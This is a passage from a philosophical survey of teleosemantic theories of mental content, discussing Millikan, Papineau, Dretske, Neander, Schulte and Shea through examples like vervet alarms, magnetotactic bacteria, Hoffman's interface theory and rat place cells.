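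He treats desires as parts with specific functions. The desire for water has the function of getting water into the body, and it has fulfilled that function even if a faulty stomach then prevents the water from doing any good. A belief that guides someone's search for water represents the condition under which the search will find water, whether or not drinking it will help the person survive. The end that a state serves can also be another representation. A state in the visual system represents an edge if a later stage uses it, in ways that suit edges, to build representations of whole objects.

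The shepherd's desire to bring in the flock is a harder case, because natural selection is unlikely to have favoured desires specifically about flocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more extreme examples. John wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, a desire with no history. Other people want sunny weather, but that desire can't help bring it about. Papineau could reply that basic desires and beliefs give content to the concepts that occur in them, and that people then recombine those concepts to form new desires. But he would need to work this out in detail.

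His account of belief raises another difficulty because actions rarely depend on a single belief. The shepherd also has to be right about where the gate is. Papineau proposes that we first find the conditions under which whole sets of beliefs lead to success, then compare the sets that share a belief to see what that belief contributes. Even so, a set of true beliefs doesn't quite guarantee success. Walking across a field also depends on gravity and oxygen, and the shepherd may have no beliefs about either. These conditions resemble the bees' need for clean air, but Papineau's formula covers only what ensures success, so it doesn't exclude them as easily as Millikan's requirement on producers does.

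### When most alarms are false

Papineau supposes that the great majority of eagle alarms are false, without claiming that this is true of real vervets. Invented numbers show how selection could favour such a system. Suppose that a troop hears 100 eagle alarms, of which 5 are true. Each upward look lowers fitness by 1 unit, and each escape from an eagle is worth 100 units.

| | True alarms | False alarms | All alarms |
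|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Benefit from escapes | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Cost of looking up | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Net gain | 495 | −95 | 400 |

The troop gains 400 units. All of the benefit comes from the 5 true alarms, and the 95 false ones reduce it. The presence of an eagle explains why looking up succeeds, and changing the explanation to "an eagle or a cloud" would add only cases in which the monkeys lost something. The false alarms are real errors, although nothing in the monkeys has broken down. Papineau compares this to sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg, though fertilising eggs is still their function.

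Selection can favour the less accurate of two systems. Suppose a more careful troop gives only 50 alarms but misses one of the 5 eagles. Its alarms are right 8 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, but it gains 400 − 50 = 350 units, which is less than the first troop gains. How much evidence the callers need before giving an alarm depends on how much harm false alarms and missed eagles do, while the content of the call depends on when the response benefits the troop.

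Real vervets make mistakes of this kind. According to Withrington, young vervets often give eagle alarms for birds that are not raptors and snake alarms for snakelike objects, and they improve with age. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, treat these as misclassifications, and they are also misclassifications on Millikan's theory.

Eliasmith's and Usher's theories also allow a state to be false most of the time, so frequent error alone is no reason to prefer an account based on use. Mimicry is a better reason, because the statistical theories allow a predator's "bee" state to come to represent droneflies. Millikan's and Papineau's theories rule this out, because refusing a bee saves the predator from a sting, while refusing a dronefly only means missing a meal.

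### Does selection reward truth?

Critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge object that evolution selects for practical success regardless of truth. Vervet alarms don't support this objection, since they are useful only when true. But a false representation can sometimes lead to success.

A false representation can lead to success by luck. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool halfway there. The monkey quenches its thirst, he says, but its belief has not done its own job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. He compares this to an insect whose camouflage delights a child, whose laughter scares off a hungry bird. The insect survives, but not because the camouflage hid it. Millikan imagines bees that follow a false dance and find nectar because a strong wind blows them off course, or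 because the owner of a bee trap catches them and carries them to a good site. She adds that it would make no difference to the dance's content if a few ancestral bees had been lucky in the same way, because the mapping rule has to explain most past successes, not all of them. This assumes that most of those successes had a common explanation. If bees had usually found nectar through various accidents, the dance would have no content.

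Cases in which a belief helps *because* it is false are harder to answer. Papineau supposes, again without vouching for the biology, that most healthy people overestimate their social standing, and that this overestimate has the function of encouraging them to be enterprising. The benefit then comes when a person of low status falsely believes that they have high status.

Papineau answers that the belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and controlling body temperature. The belief boosts confidence, and it also guides action towards whatever the person currently wants. He holds that the second function fixes its content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, because they believe their high status will win it for them, will get the money only if the belief is true. The belief presumably makes people bolder because it enters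 into their decisions as a belief about high status, so the boost to confidence depends on the belief's ordinary role in guiding action. This gives Papineau a reply if a critic objects that he has chosen whichever function gives the content he wants.

Such cases may also be rare. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, looked for false beliefs that had been systematically adaptive in themselves. They excluded lucky falsehoods, cautious policies that involve no real belief, and by-products of a biased system. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of oneself, met their criteria. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, doubts that even these do.

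The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make a more sweeping claim, that natural selection generally works against accurate perception. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated animals that compete in pairs for territories. In one of their games there are three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of a resource. A middling amount is best, because the payoff follows a bell curve with its peak at 50, and the animals pay for the information they use. There are three types of animal:

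- "truth" animals see the exact amount in each territory;
- "critical realist" animals see only three colours, which follow the order of the amounts, so that red is low, yellow is middling and green is high;
- "interface" animals also see three colours, but these follow the payoffs, so that a single colour can cover both very low and very high amounts.

Interface animals took over if seeing the truth reduced the truth animals' expected payoff by more than about 4.3 per cent. If the reduction was smaller, the truth animals won. The critical realists died out whenever the starting population included interface animals. With 30 resources in each territory, interface animals won if the reduction was more than 0.5 per cent.

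So the truth animals lost because the penalty for exact information was high. The critical realists' penalty was no larger than the interface animals', but they had only three colours and had to assign them by the order of the amounts rather than by their payoffs. *The Interface Theory of Perception* generalises from the comparison between these last two, claiming that accurate perceptions are never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to payoffs. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) supports the claim with a theorem that compares a strategy of maximising expected payoff with one of estimating the true state of the world.

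Whether these results are a problem for teleosemantics depends on what the colours represent. Hoffman and colleagues count a perception as accurate only if it preserves relations in the world, such as the order of the amounts. Millikan and Papineau would ask why choosing a territory of a certain colour succeeded, and the answer is that the territory was good for the animal. If that is what the colours represent, interface animals perceive the value of territories accurately, although they don't perceive the amounts.

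*Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (Cohen, 2015) argues that Hoffman's case rests on misunderstandings from the start. One of Hoffman's examples of inaccurate perception is a male jewel beetle that tries to mate with brown beer bottles. Cohen points out that the beetle may be correctly representing a shiny brown surface. A theory based on use would probably agree with Hoffman that the beetle is wrong, since attempts to mate succeed only with females. But we need a theory of content to decide whether the beetle is wrong, and Hoffman's simulations don't supply one.

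In a reply to Cohen in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman denied that perceptions accurately represent even fitness. He described them as solutions just good enough to beat the competition. That seems compatible with teleosemantics, since a state can represent value and still often be false, as the eagle alarms are.

The problem with this defence is that it makes perception accurate about usefulness, whereas scientists usually take perceivers to represent features that don't depend on the perceiver. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez accepts Hoffman's definition of accuracy and argues that selection often favours accurate perception anyway. His model is based on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. The strength of the smell ranges from 0 to 1, and the best strength is 0.2 on dark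 trees and 0.8 on light trees. The beetle's sense of smell produces one of four signals, and the beetle sees the colour. The best signals that follow the payoffs for both colours at once give the beetle an average payoff of 0.44. Signals that preserve the order of the smells give it 0.66, because it can choose the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. This advantage disappears only if the two payoff curves mostly overlap.

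Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, make a similar argument about goals. A person may want a stick as kindling one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same either way. In their simulations, when a fixed perceptual system had to serve a larger number of independent goals, the fittest systems were more accurate. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, find that partly accurate perception also does better in Hoffman's model when the environment can change.

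These results fit Papineau's view that a state guiding many kinds of behaviour represents whatever condition allows all of them to succeed. An animal with only one use for a state may represent little more than "good for me", while an animal that uses the same state for many purposes is more likely to represent a feature such as the strength of a smell.

### Contents that are too weak or too specific

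Peacocke objects that the theory might give beliefs contents that are too weak. Suppose someone believes something about all stars. Some stars are so distant that nothing from them can ever reach this person, so they make no difference to whether the person's actions succeed, and it is unclear why the belief should be about them too. Millikan replies that the rule for beliefs about *all* of something comes from everyday cases, not from what makes this particular belief useful. If someone believes that all the cookies have been eaten, for example, every cookie matters to what they do next. The same rule then applies to stars, just as the rule for dances applies to a dance at 84 degrees.

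Neander objects that the contents are too specific. Catching a fly did not help a frog's ancestors if the fly was infected and killed them, or if a nearby crow ate them. The successes that explain selection all involved uninfected food and no crow. It seems to follow that the frog's visual state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

Millikan answers much as she did about bee-eaters. The state could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing the state in just those circumstances. That function would require the system to be sensitive to some sign that the food was uninfected and that no crow was near it, but no such sign was available.

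Withrington thinks this answer fails, and applies the objection to vervets. A leopard that has just eaten is no immediate danger unless it has cubs to feed, so running into a tree was useful only when the leopard was hungry or had cubs. The "leopard" call should then mean something like "hungry leopard". Millikan would reply that the callers are not sensitive to hunger. But if sensitivity is only correlation, they are sensitive to it, because the calls are more common when there is a hungry leopard nearby than when there isn't.

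Millikan could require more than correlation by excluding any condition that makes no further difference to whether the monkeys call. This would exclude the leopard's hunger, which makes no difference once a leopard is in view. But it would also exclude the leopard itself, because once something that looks like a leopard is in view, it makes no difference whether it really is one. The call would then mean "leopard-looking thing".

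Withrington proposes that a signal represents a condition only if the condition both explains why responding to the signal was beneficial and is among the signal's causes. Leopards meet both requirements. Their hunger doesn't cause the calls, and their look, which does, isn't what harms the monkeys, so it doesn't explain why responding was beneficial. He defends this result by appealing to ethology. Common marmosets, for example, have a call that they give when they see insects but not when they see fruit, and monkeys that hear a recording of it search for insects. Ethologists say that the call signals insect food. If benefit alone fixed the content, the call would arguably mean "protein", since protein is what makes insects valuable to marmosets. Millikan could deny that ethologists' descriptions settle the matter, but she presents her own theory as agreeing with them about the vervets.

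The proposal requires that being a leopard cause the calls in a way that being hungry does not. The monkeys respond to a certain shape and a spotted coat, which a leopard has because it is a leopard, whether or not it is hungry. This is a reason to treat the two properties differently. But the shape and the coat are what act on the monkeys' eyes, so someone who thinks that a sense represents only what it responds to could say that the monkeys see only the shape and the coat.

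## Content from what a sense was selected to respond to

Millikan and Papineau derive content mainly from what makes a response succeed. Other teleosemantic theorists start from what acts on the senses, such as the leopard's shape and spotted coat. On their view, a perceptual state represents whatever some part of the animal has the function of detecting or responding to.

### Dretske's bacteria

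Fred Dretske took this approach in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". He kept natural meaning, which cannot be false, and added *functional meaning*, which can. Feser (2010) explains the difference with a doorbell. A faulty doorbell may ring when nobody has pressed the button. We still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate this. But the bell gets its function from people, so Dretske looked for functions that come from an organism's own needs.

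His example was a marine bacterium that oxygen kills. It contains magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line it up with the surrounding magnetic field. In northern seas the Earth's field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that swims along it moves away from the surface and into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim upwards and die.

Whether this is what Dretske called "nature's way of making a mistake" depends on the function of the magnetosomes. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they indicated it wrongly. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, and the bacterium died only because the field no longer led to safety. Dretske found no reason to prefer the first description. The bacterium can detect the sediment only through the field, so any selection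 for indicating one was also selection for indicating the other. He concluded that the case is ambiguous.

Millikan could say that the bacterium's sensor represents the sediment, because following the magnetic field helped earlier bacteria only when it led them there. Dretske can't use this reason without making content depend on what the consumer needs rather than on what the sensor indicates.

### Learning new routes to the same thing

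One possible remedy is to add a second sensor. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) describes a bacterium that also detects the bright light of surface water. Either the light or the magnetic field can now send it in the right direction, so neither is necessary. They share a connection with oxygen. But a critic can say that the bacterium's state indicates "this magnetic field or bright light", which would be accurate even when a bar magnet had produced the field. Adding a third sensor would not help, because the critic could add whatever it detects to the list.

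Dretske responded by requiring that the animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same object. Garson's example, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, is a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to detect them by smell. Two kinds of stimuli trigger its "snake" state before it learns the smell and three do afterwards, and the list has no fixed limit. If the state has the same content throughout, that content can't be any of these lists, but it can be "snake".

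But it isn't obvious why the content should stay the same. Richardson points out that a person who has learned the word "cow" goes on using it for cows, but this helps less with a rat, whose state could change its content each time the rat learns something. Garson replies that the mechanism's function is to produce the state in response to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of producing it in response to any particular list of stimuli.

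This excludes the lists but suggests another rival, "a stimulus that learning has recruited". That description also stays the same over time, and it is about what reaches the rat's eyes, ears and nose. Garson could say that learning has the function of recruiting only stimuli that go with snakes. But then the function of learning excludes the rival, and the fact that the list can always grow contributes little to excluding it. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, is more sceptical still, arguing that the appeal to learning does not show that misrepresentation is possible.

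The learning requirement also has the awkward consequence that an inborn perceptual system never misrepresents anything if it can't learn new ways of producing its states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement by 1988, though he still thought it necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. That left him without an account of how inborn senses represent distant things.

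### How reliable must an indicator be?

Dretske also needed to say how reliably a state must correlate with something before it can acquire the function of indicating it. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, develops this criticism into a dilemma, using the example of a bird that learns to peck at flies.

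To illustrate the dilemma, suppose that an inner state N occurs 100 times while the bird is learning. Each time, a small, dark, moving speck is in front of the bird. The speck is prey on 80 of these occasions, a fly on 70 of those 80, and a housefly on 50 of those 70.

On the strict reading, indication requires a guarantee. Only "speck" meets this requirement, so the content is determinate. But then the bird is never wrong about the 20 specks that weren't prey. N could mean "prey" only if the bird had learned in a place where every such speck was prey, and N could then be false only after the bird had left. Buckner objects that real animals make mistakes while they learn, settle for imperfect signals when better ones are too hard to get, and live among things that deceive them. Like Fodor, he doubts that learning has a clear end, since human experts can improve for decades.

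On the looser reading, N can indicate something with a probability below 1. N can then be false even during learning, which is the right result. But it now indicates a speck (with probability 1), prey (0.8), a fly (0.7) and a housefly (0.5), and the idea of indication gives no reason to choose one of these as N's content. Buckner adds that rewards don't settle the choice either, because all four are correlated with food to some degree. But rewards may favor "prey", which matches them exactly if the bird can eat all the prey and nothing else. Anyone who chooses "prey" for this reason, though, is explaining content by the success of the pecking, as Millikan and Papineau do.

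### Neander's response functions

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander keeps Dretske's idea that perceptual systems have the function of carrying information, but defines information in terms of causes rather than probabilities. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A system has a *response function* if selection favoured it for responding in a particular way. If selection favoured the human visual system for going into a state, RED, in response to red things, then RED represents red, even if red things sometimes fail to cause RED and other things sometimes cause it.

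A ripe tomato is red, but it is also round and edible, and Neander needs to say which of these properties the visual system responds to. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes her test. Suppose an event causes a state. It does so because it has property D, and not because it has property Q, if and only if:

- the state would still have occurred if the event had had D but not Q;
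- the state would not have occurred if the event had had Q but not D.

A red plastic ball would have caused the representation RED and an edible green tomato would not, so the visual system responds to the tomato's redness and not to its food value. Selection can't have favoured the system for a sensitivity it never had. Neander also uses this argument to avoid contents like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

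The test doesn't exclude the light that the tomato reflects, or the pattern on the retina. Neander accepts that the visual system has the function of responding to these as well, because it responds to red surfaces *by* responding to light. Her definition therefore has two clauses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a sensory state R, produced by a system S, has the content "C is present", and not "Prox-C is present" (where a Prox-C is something closer to R in the causal chain), if:

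1. selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs; and
2. if selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to both Cs and Prox-Cs, it favoured the response to Prox-Cs because that was a means of responding to Cs, and not the other way round.

Responding to light helped our ancestors because it let them respond to the surfaces of things. They did not respond to surfaces as a way of responding to light, so RED represents a red surface.

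Extending the definition to Dretske's bacteria gives a result he did not consider. A lack of oxygen in the sediment does not cause the magnetosomes to turn, so the first clause excludes "oxygen-free sediment" as the content. The Earth's magnetism does cause them to turn, through the local field. Responding to the local field was arguably a means of responding to the Earth's, so the content would be something like "the Earth's north is this way". The bar magnet then does produce an error, but about north rather than oxygen.

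### Seeing red where there is none

A grey patch can look reddish when bright green surrounds it. This colour-contrast illusion can occur even when the visual system is working normally. The system compares the light from a patch with the light from its surroundings, which usually helps people see colours correctly under tinted lighting.

On Neander's theory, the illusion is an error because RED has the function of occurring in response to something red in the relevant part of the visual field, and the patch is grey. This result depends on the theory's second clause. The patch sends the eye less green light than its surroundings do, and red things on a green background produce a similar contrast. If RED represented the contrast, it would be accurate and there would be no illusion.

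The disjunction problem arises here too. Our ancestors presumably saw grey things among green leaves, and some of those things caused RED. Neander can reply that "red, or grey surrounded by green" is not the content, for the same reason that thumping is not a function of the heart. Telling red things from others could have helped an animal find fruit, for example, whereas taking grey things for red ones did it no good. So her theory does use past benefits to decide which responses count, and it then takes the content from the causes of those responses.

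It is less clear whether the observer's visual state misrepresents the dog in the field. A convincing model of a sheep would cause the same visual state as a sheep, so by Neander's test the visual system responds to how sheep look, not to their being sheep. If the state represents a pale, woolly animal, it is false of a smooth-haired dog. If it represents only a four-legged shape of a certain size, it is true, and the observer's mistake is the further judgement that the shape is a sheep. Neander offers her theory only for sensory and perceptual states, so it can't explain what gives that judgement its content. Millikan points out that some thoughts can't get their content from their causes, since a thought about tomorrow is never caused by tomorrow. This doesn't refute a theory of perception, but the theory still needs to be connected with an account of concepts.

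Paul Pietroski invented a case in which theories based on response and theories based on use assign clearly different contents to the same state. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state, B, that occurs in response to red. The mutants enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Neander holds that B represents red, while Millikan accepts that on her theory it represents something like "fewer snorf this way".

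Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would go to it. The kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But an animal that enjoys seeing red has reason enough to climb, and a scientist who wants to know how kimu vision works may not care whether the climb is reasonable. "Red" seems the better description of what the kimu see, though it implies that a kimu that follows the flag to its death has perceived everything correctly.

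### How far out should the content go?

Price and Marc Artiga question whether Neander's second clause is consistent with her basic idea. If a state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and the system has the function of responding to light, it is unclear why light should not be part of the content. Peter Schulte defends Neander here. The two clauses are consistent if the first is used to identify candidate contents and the second to narrow them down. But the second clause then needs a justification beyond the idea of a response function, and Schulte himself argues that it can yield the wrong candidate.

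Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium. Toads need potassium, and they evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. Potassium causes the redness, which causes the toad's visual state, so the toad's visual system has the function of responding to both. Responding to the red was a means of responding to the potassium. The second clause therefore implies that the toad *sees* that the insect is rich in potassium. Neander did not want this result, because she thinks vision represents surface features and not hidden ones. Schulte suggests that smell may provide real examples of the same problem.

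The case depends on the redness always having the same hidden cause. People see red in fruit, blood, flowers and sunsets, which are red for different reasons, so human RED has no single hidden cause. The difficulty is more serious for a sense that selection shaped to detect one kind of object.

### Constancy mechanisms

Schulte's own solution, published in 2018, relies on *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to keep track of a stable feature of an object while the stimulation from it changes. (Tyler Burge goes further and treats constancy as a test of whether an organism has perceptual representations at all.) In one of Schulte's examples, a toad's visual system produces the same state in response to an object 1 cm high whether the object is about 29 cm away and takes up 2 degrees of the visual field, or less than 2 cm away and takes up 32 degrees. When earlier toads produced this state in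 ways that helped selection to preserve their visual system, an object of that size was always present, but no single retinal pattern was.

Two further conditions rule out the remaining rivals. A long disjunction of retinal patterns was also present every time, so Schulte says that a state represents the most *natural*, that is, the least disjunctive, of its normal causes. If two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more *immediate* one. The toad therefore sees a red insect and not a potassium-rich one.

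Balthazar doubts that constancy rules out the stimulation at the eye. He describes a visual system that keeps colours constant simply by treating the brightest region in view as a white surface. Suppose two surfaces fill the field of view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is grey and reflects half.

| | Light falling on A | Light falling on B | Light reaching the eye from A | Light reaching the eye from B | Surface that looks white |
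|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Half the light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Uneven light | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B |

When the light halves, the amount reaching the eye from A falls from 6 to 3, but A still looks white, so the system has colour constancy. In uneven light the grey surface looks white, which is an illusion. The problem for Schulte is that a region brighter than the rest was also present at the eye whenever A correctly looked white. If the state represents that brighter region, it is accurate in the uneven light as well, and there is no illusion.

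The immediacy condition makes this worse, because the pattern of light is closer to the observer than the surface. Schulte has to say that being white is more natural than being the brightest region. Balthazar replies that "brightest region" is a relation, not a disjunction. The physical basis of many colours is also relational. For example, an atom with vacant orbitals 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts above its electrons absorbs light of only those two energies, so what it absorbs depends on the difference between energy levels. A surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light is no more clearly natural, because many unrelated physical mechanisms can produce it.

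His example is easy to state because the mechanism is so crude. Real visual systems combine many cues, and the property shared by every pattern of light that makes something look white may be very hard to describe without mentioning white surfaces. That helps Schulte somewhat, but as long as the state depends on the light reaching the eye, the patterns that produce it will share *some* property, so his theory needs a clear standard of naturalness. Neander's second clause would immediately exclude the brightest region, since responding to it was a means of responding to white surfaces, but Schulte replaced that clause because of the potassium case.

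Garson raises three objections of his own. The first is that constancy is only one way for many different stimuli to produce the same state. Dretske had already made the general point, which also covers an animal that detects a snake by sight, sound or touch. Schulte gives no reason for restricting it to constancies within a single sense. He could answer that he set out to explain only sensory states, but Garson would still prefer the more general theory.

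His second objection is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. It excludes disjunctions of stimuli by stipulation, whereas Dretske's theory excludes them on the basis of a fact about animals that learn. The third is that the potassium case isn't about distality. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the dispute is over which property the state represents the insect as having. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't make the choice between "red" and "potassium-rich" any easier, and Garson accepts that Neander's followers have to deal with the case. He recommends adding Dretske's solution to Neander's theory.

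In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail and that Garson's alternative isn't viable. He raises two problems for the alternative, and both seem serious. First, it is an open empirical question how many perceptual systems can recruit new stimuli the way the kangaroo rat does, and a toad may see insects at a distance even if it can't do this. Second, if learning gives a system new response functions, the content arguably changes with them, which Dretske had to rule out.

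### Seen motion and distance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to Neander's requirement that a perceived property help to cause the perception. One, from E. J. Green, concerns motion. When someone watches a ball roll past, the visual state seems to represent one thing moving from place to place. But the visual state would be the same if the ball vanished at each point and an identical ball appeared at the next. By Neander's test, the visual system therefore responds to something being in one place and then something being in the next, not to anything moving between them.

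This limits what the theory can count as an illusion. When still lights flashed in quick succession look like one moving light, a visual state is accurate if it represents only something here and then something there. The second clause doesn't add movement to the content, because it chooses only among things the system responds to, and by the test the system does not respond to movement as such.

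Todd Ganson's objection to Neander's theory is that some visual cues correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. In natural scenes, for example, when two regions meet at a curved edge, the region that bulges outwards tends to be the nearer one. A visual system that uses this cue seems to represent which region is nearer. But being nearer plays no part in causing the region's shape, so on Neander's theory the resulting state can't represent which region is nearer.

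One could drop the causal requirement and say that a state represents what it has the function of *varying with*. On this view, the visual state could represent distance. Collier defends such a theory, arguing that Neander's causal version can't fully explain behaviour. But the magnetosomes' direction also varied with the direction of oxygen-free sediment, although the sediment did not cause it, so the ambiguity that troubled Dretske returns. Collier accepts that the theory sometimes gives one state several contents, and holds that each helps to explain something different. This may be acceptable when the contents are true or false together. But when a bar magnet is beside the bacterium, one content is true and another is false, and a defender of the theory still has to say whether the bacterium has made a mistake.

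## Content from learned and stabilised success

Natural selection works over many generations, but animals acquire many of their representations within a lifetime. The shepherd, for example, learned to tell sheep from dogs. If the content of R, the shepherd's visual state, depends on a function, that function probably has a more recent source than natural selection.

### Functions without ancestors

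Millikan answers, as she does for new bee dances, that a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that made it. If a cuttlefish settles on some gravel and its skin takes on a pattern that no cuttlefish has ever displayed, the pattern has the *derived function* of matching this gravel, because the mechanism that made it was selected for matching the skin to whatever lies beneath.

R might get its function in the same way, from a learning mechanism that selection favoured for producing states that pick out useful kinds of thing. But the gravel under the cuttlefish fixes what its skin is supposed to match, and it is harder to find anything that fixes what R is supposed to pick out. The mechanism's general function doesn't determine whether it was adjusting R to sheep or to anything that looks like a sheep in the dark.

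Natural selection normally involves items that reproduce at different rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson argues that *differential retention*, in which some items last while others disappear, should also count as selection. In newborn mammals, for example, several nerve fibres connect to a single muscle fibre, and within weeks only one connection remains. That connection has left no copies of itself, but if it survived because it was better than its rivals at making the muscle contract, then on Garson's view its function is to make the muscle contract. Learning could give functions to connections in the brain in a similar way.

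This idea needs some restriction because retention is so common. Hard pebbles last longer on a beach than soft ones, but being hard isn't their function. One could require that the items compete to be retained, as the nerve fibres do and pebbles don't.

### Outcomes that a system keeps producing

Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics* allows several kinds of history to give rise to content. Shea (2018) builds the theory from case studies of how brains process information in *Representation in cognitive science*. It covers *subpersonal* representations, which belong to parts of a person or animal, and leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious states. It could therefore apply to processing in the shepherd's visual system, but not to the judgement that there is a sheep in the field.

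The theory starts from what a system achieves. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, quotes Shea's definitions. An output is a *robust outcome* if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A rat that reaches food from many starting points, for example, does so robustly. An output is *stabilised* if at least one of three processes has systematically kept the system producing it:

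- natural selection, if producing the output helped systems of this kind to survive and reproduce;
- learning, if the output brought feedback that strengthened the system's disposition to produce it;
- persistence, if the output helps an individual organism to stay alive.

Dupre's (2020) review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* illustrates the third process with earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for them to live in.

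A robust outcome is a *task function* if it is stabilised or if someone deliberately designed the system to produce it, so a new thermostat can have a task function before anybody switches it on. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, notes that Shea mostly sets design aside, because a designer's intentions already have content and so can't explain where content first comes from. Even so, the definition is broad enough for Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, to think that the theory might extend to language models, and for Shea to say that a creature without any history would start to acquire content once it began to learn.

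A system can have a task function without representing anything. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body. Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply*, accepts that this seems to be a robust outcome, but says that the frog may achieve it with a collection of direct circuits from skin to muscle. A system has representations only if it performs its function by processing inner states that stand in useful relations to the world.

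### Relations that a system can exploit

The first such relation is correlation. In Shea's sense, R carries information about a condition if the probability of the condition given R differs from its overall probability. This is far weaker than Dretske's indication, which requires R to guarantee the condition. The psychologist Randy Gallistel thought it too weak. Shea replies in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* that even a stronger measure of correlation would not settle the content, and that the other parts of the theory should narrow it down.

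The second relation is *structural correspondence*, in which relations among inner states match relations among things in the world, as distances on a map match distances in a city. As with the bee dance, such matches are too easy to find, because even a random pairing of neurons with places produces some. Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if later processing depends on the relation among the neurons and the match helps to explain the system's success. Gallistel suggests that the brain uses relations among its representations of places in this way, but not among its representations of colours.

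To derive content from these relations, Shea asks which of them explain how the system came to perform its task function. If a state's correlation with a condition explains this directly, without depending on a further correlation, the state carries what he calls *unmediated explanatory information* about that condition. A state represents a condition if it carries this information and plays its part in an algorithm, a series of steps by which some inner states produce others and finally behaviour.

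### How a rat plans a route

Place cells are neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. In Shea's example, a rat at location L in a maze sees some food, goes through a series of internal computations and takes an efficient route to it. On an earlier occasion it set off from L and found food elsewhere, which reinforced the whole pattern of computation and behaviour. A certain place cell was firing at the time. Its firing correlates with at least three conditions:

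- the rat is at L;
- there is a little black dot on the floor where the rat is;
- certain visible features surround the rat at certain angles to one another.

Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. The dot and the visible features help explain this only if we add that they make it likely that the rat is at L. The cell's firing therefore represents that the rat is at L.

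Now suppose an experimenter rearranges the visible features so that the cell fires when the rat is at another location, M. The rat sets off in the direction that would have taken it from L to the food, and runs into a wall. The cell has misrepresented the rat's location. If the firing had instead represented the arrangement of visible features, it would have been accurate, and the rat's failure would need another explanation.

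The rat also has to choose a route. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, and chains of this activity can run from the cell for L to the cell for the food's location. Shea suggests that the rat's brain uses these chains to calculate routes. If so, when two cells fire together, their joint firing represents that their places are close to each other. This can be wrong even when each cell represents its own place correctly. If someone had lengthened a passage overnight, a chain could represent its ends as closer together than they now are.

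Whether rats represent distances in this way depends on how the hippocampus works. Camp (2021), in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, asks when a system that uses such a correspondence has a map. In reply, Shea considers three possible systems that she distinguishes. The first keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has moved. Cells firing together may have helped to build the list, but their firing together doesn't represent closeness, because the rat consults only the list. The second runs through separate chains of cells and uses the time each step takes to work out how far apart the places are. In the third, activity spreads through the whole network at once, so that a single pattern represents how a large part of the maze fits together. Shea counts the second and third as structural representations, but agrees that only the third should be called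 a "cognitive map". He also concedes that much of the evidence he cited is consistent with the first.

The neuroscientist John Krakauer doubts that the chains guide the rat's behaviour. Shea replied in 2021 that newer evidence from humans suggests, though not conclusively, that they do. If Krakauer is right, the example fails, but the theory could survive. The theory would then imply that the chains don't represent distances, because they contribute nothing to finding food. Artiga (2026) argues more generally that, on any interpretation of structural representation, it is unclear whether the concept can play the theoretical role philosophers have recently given it.

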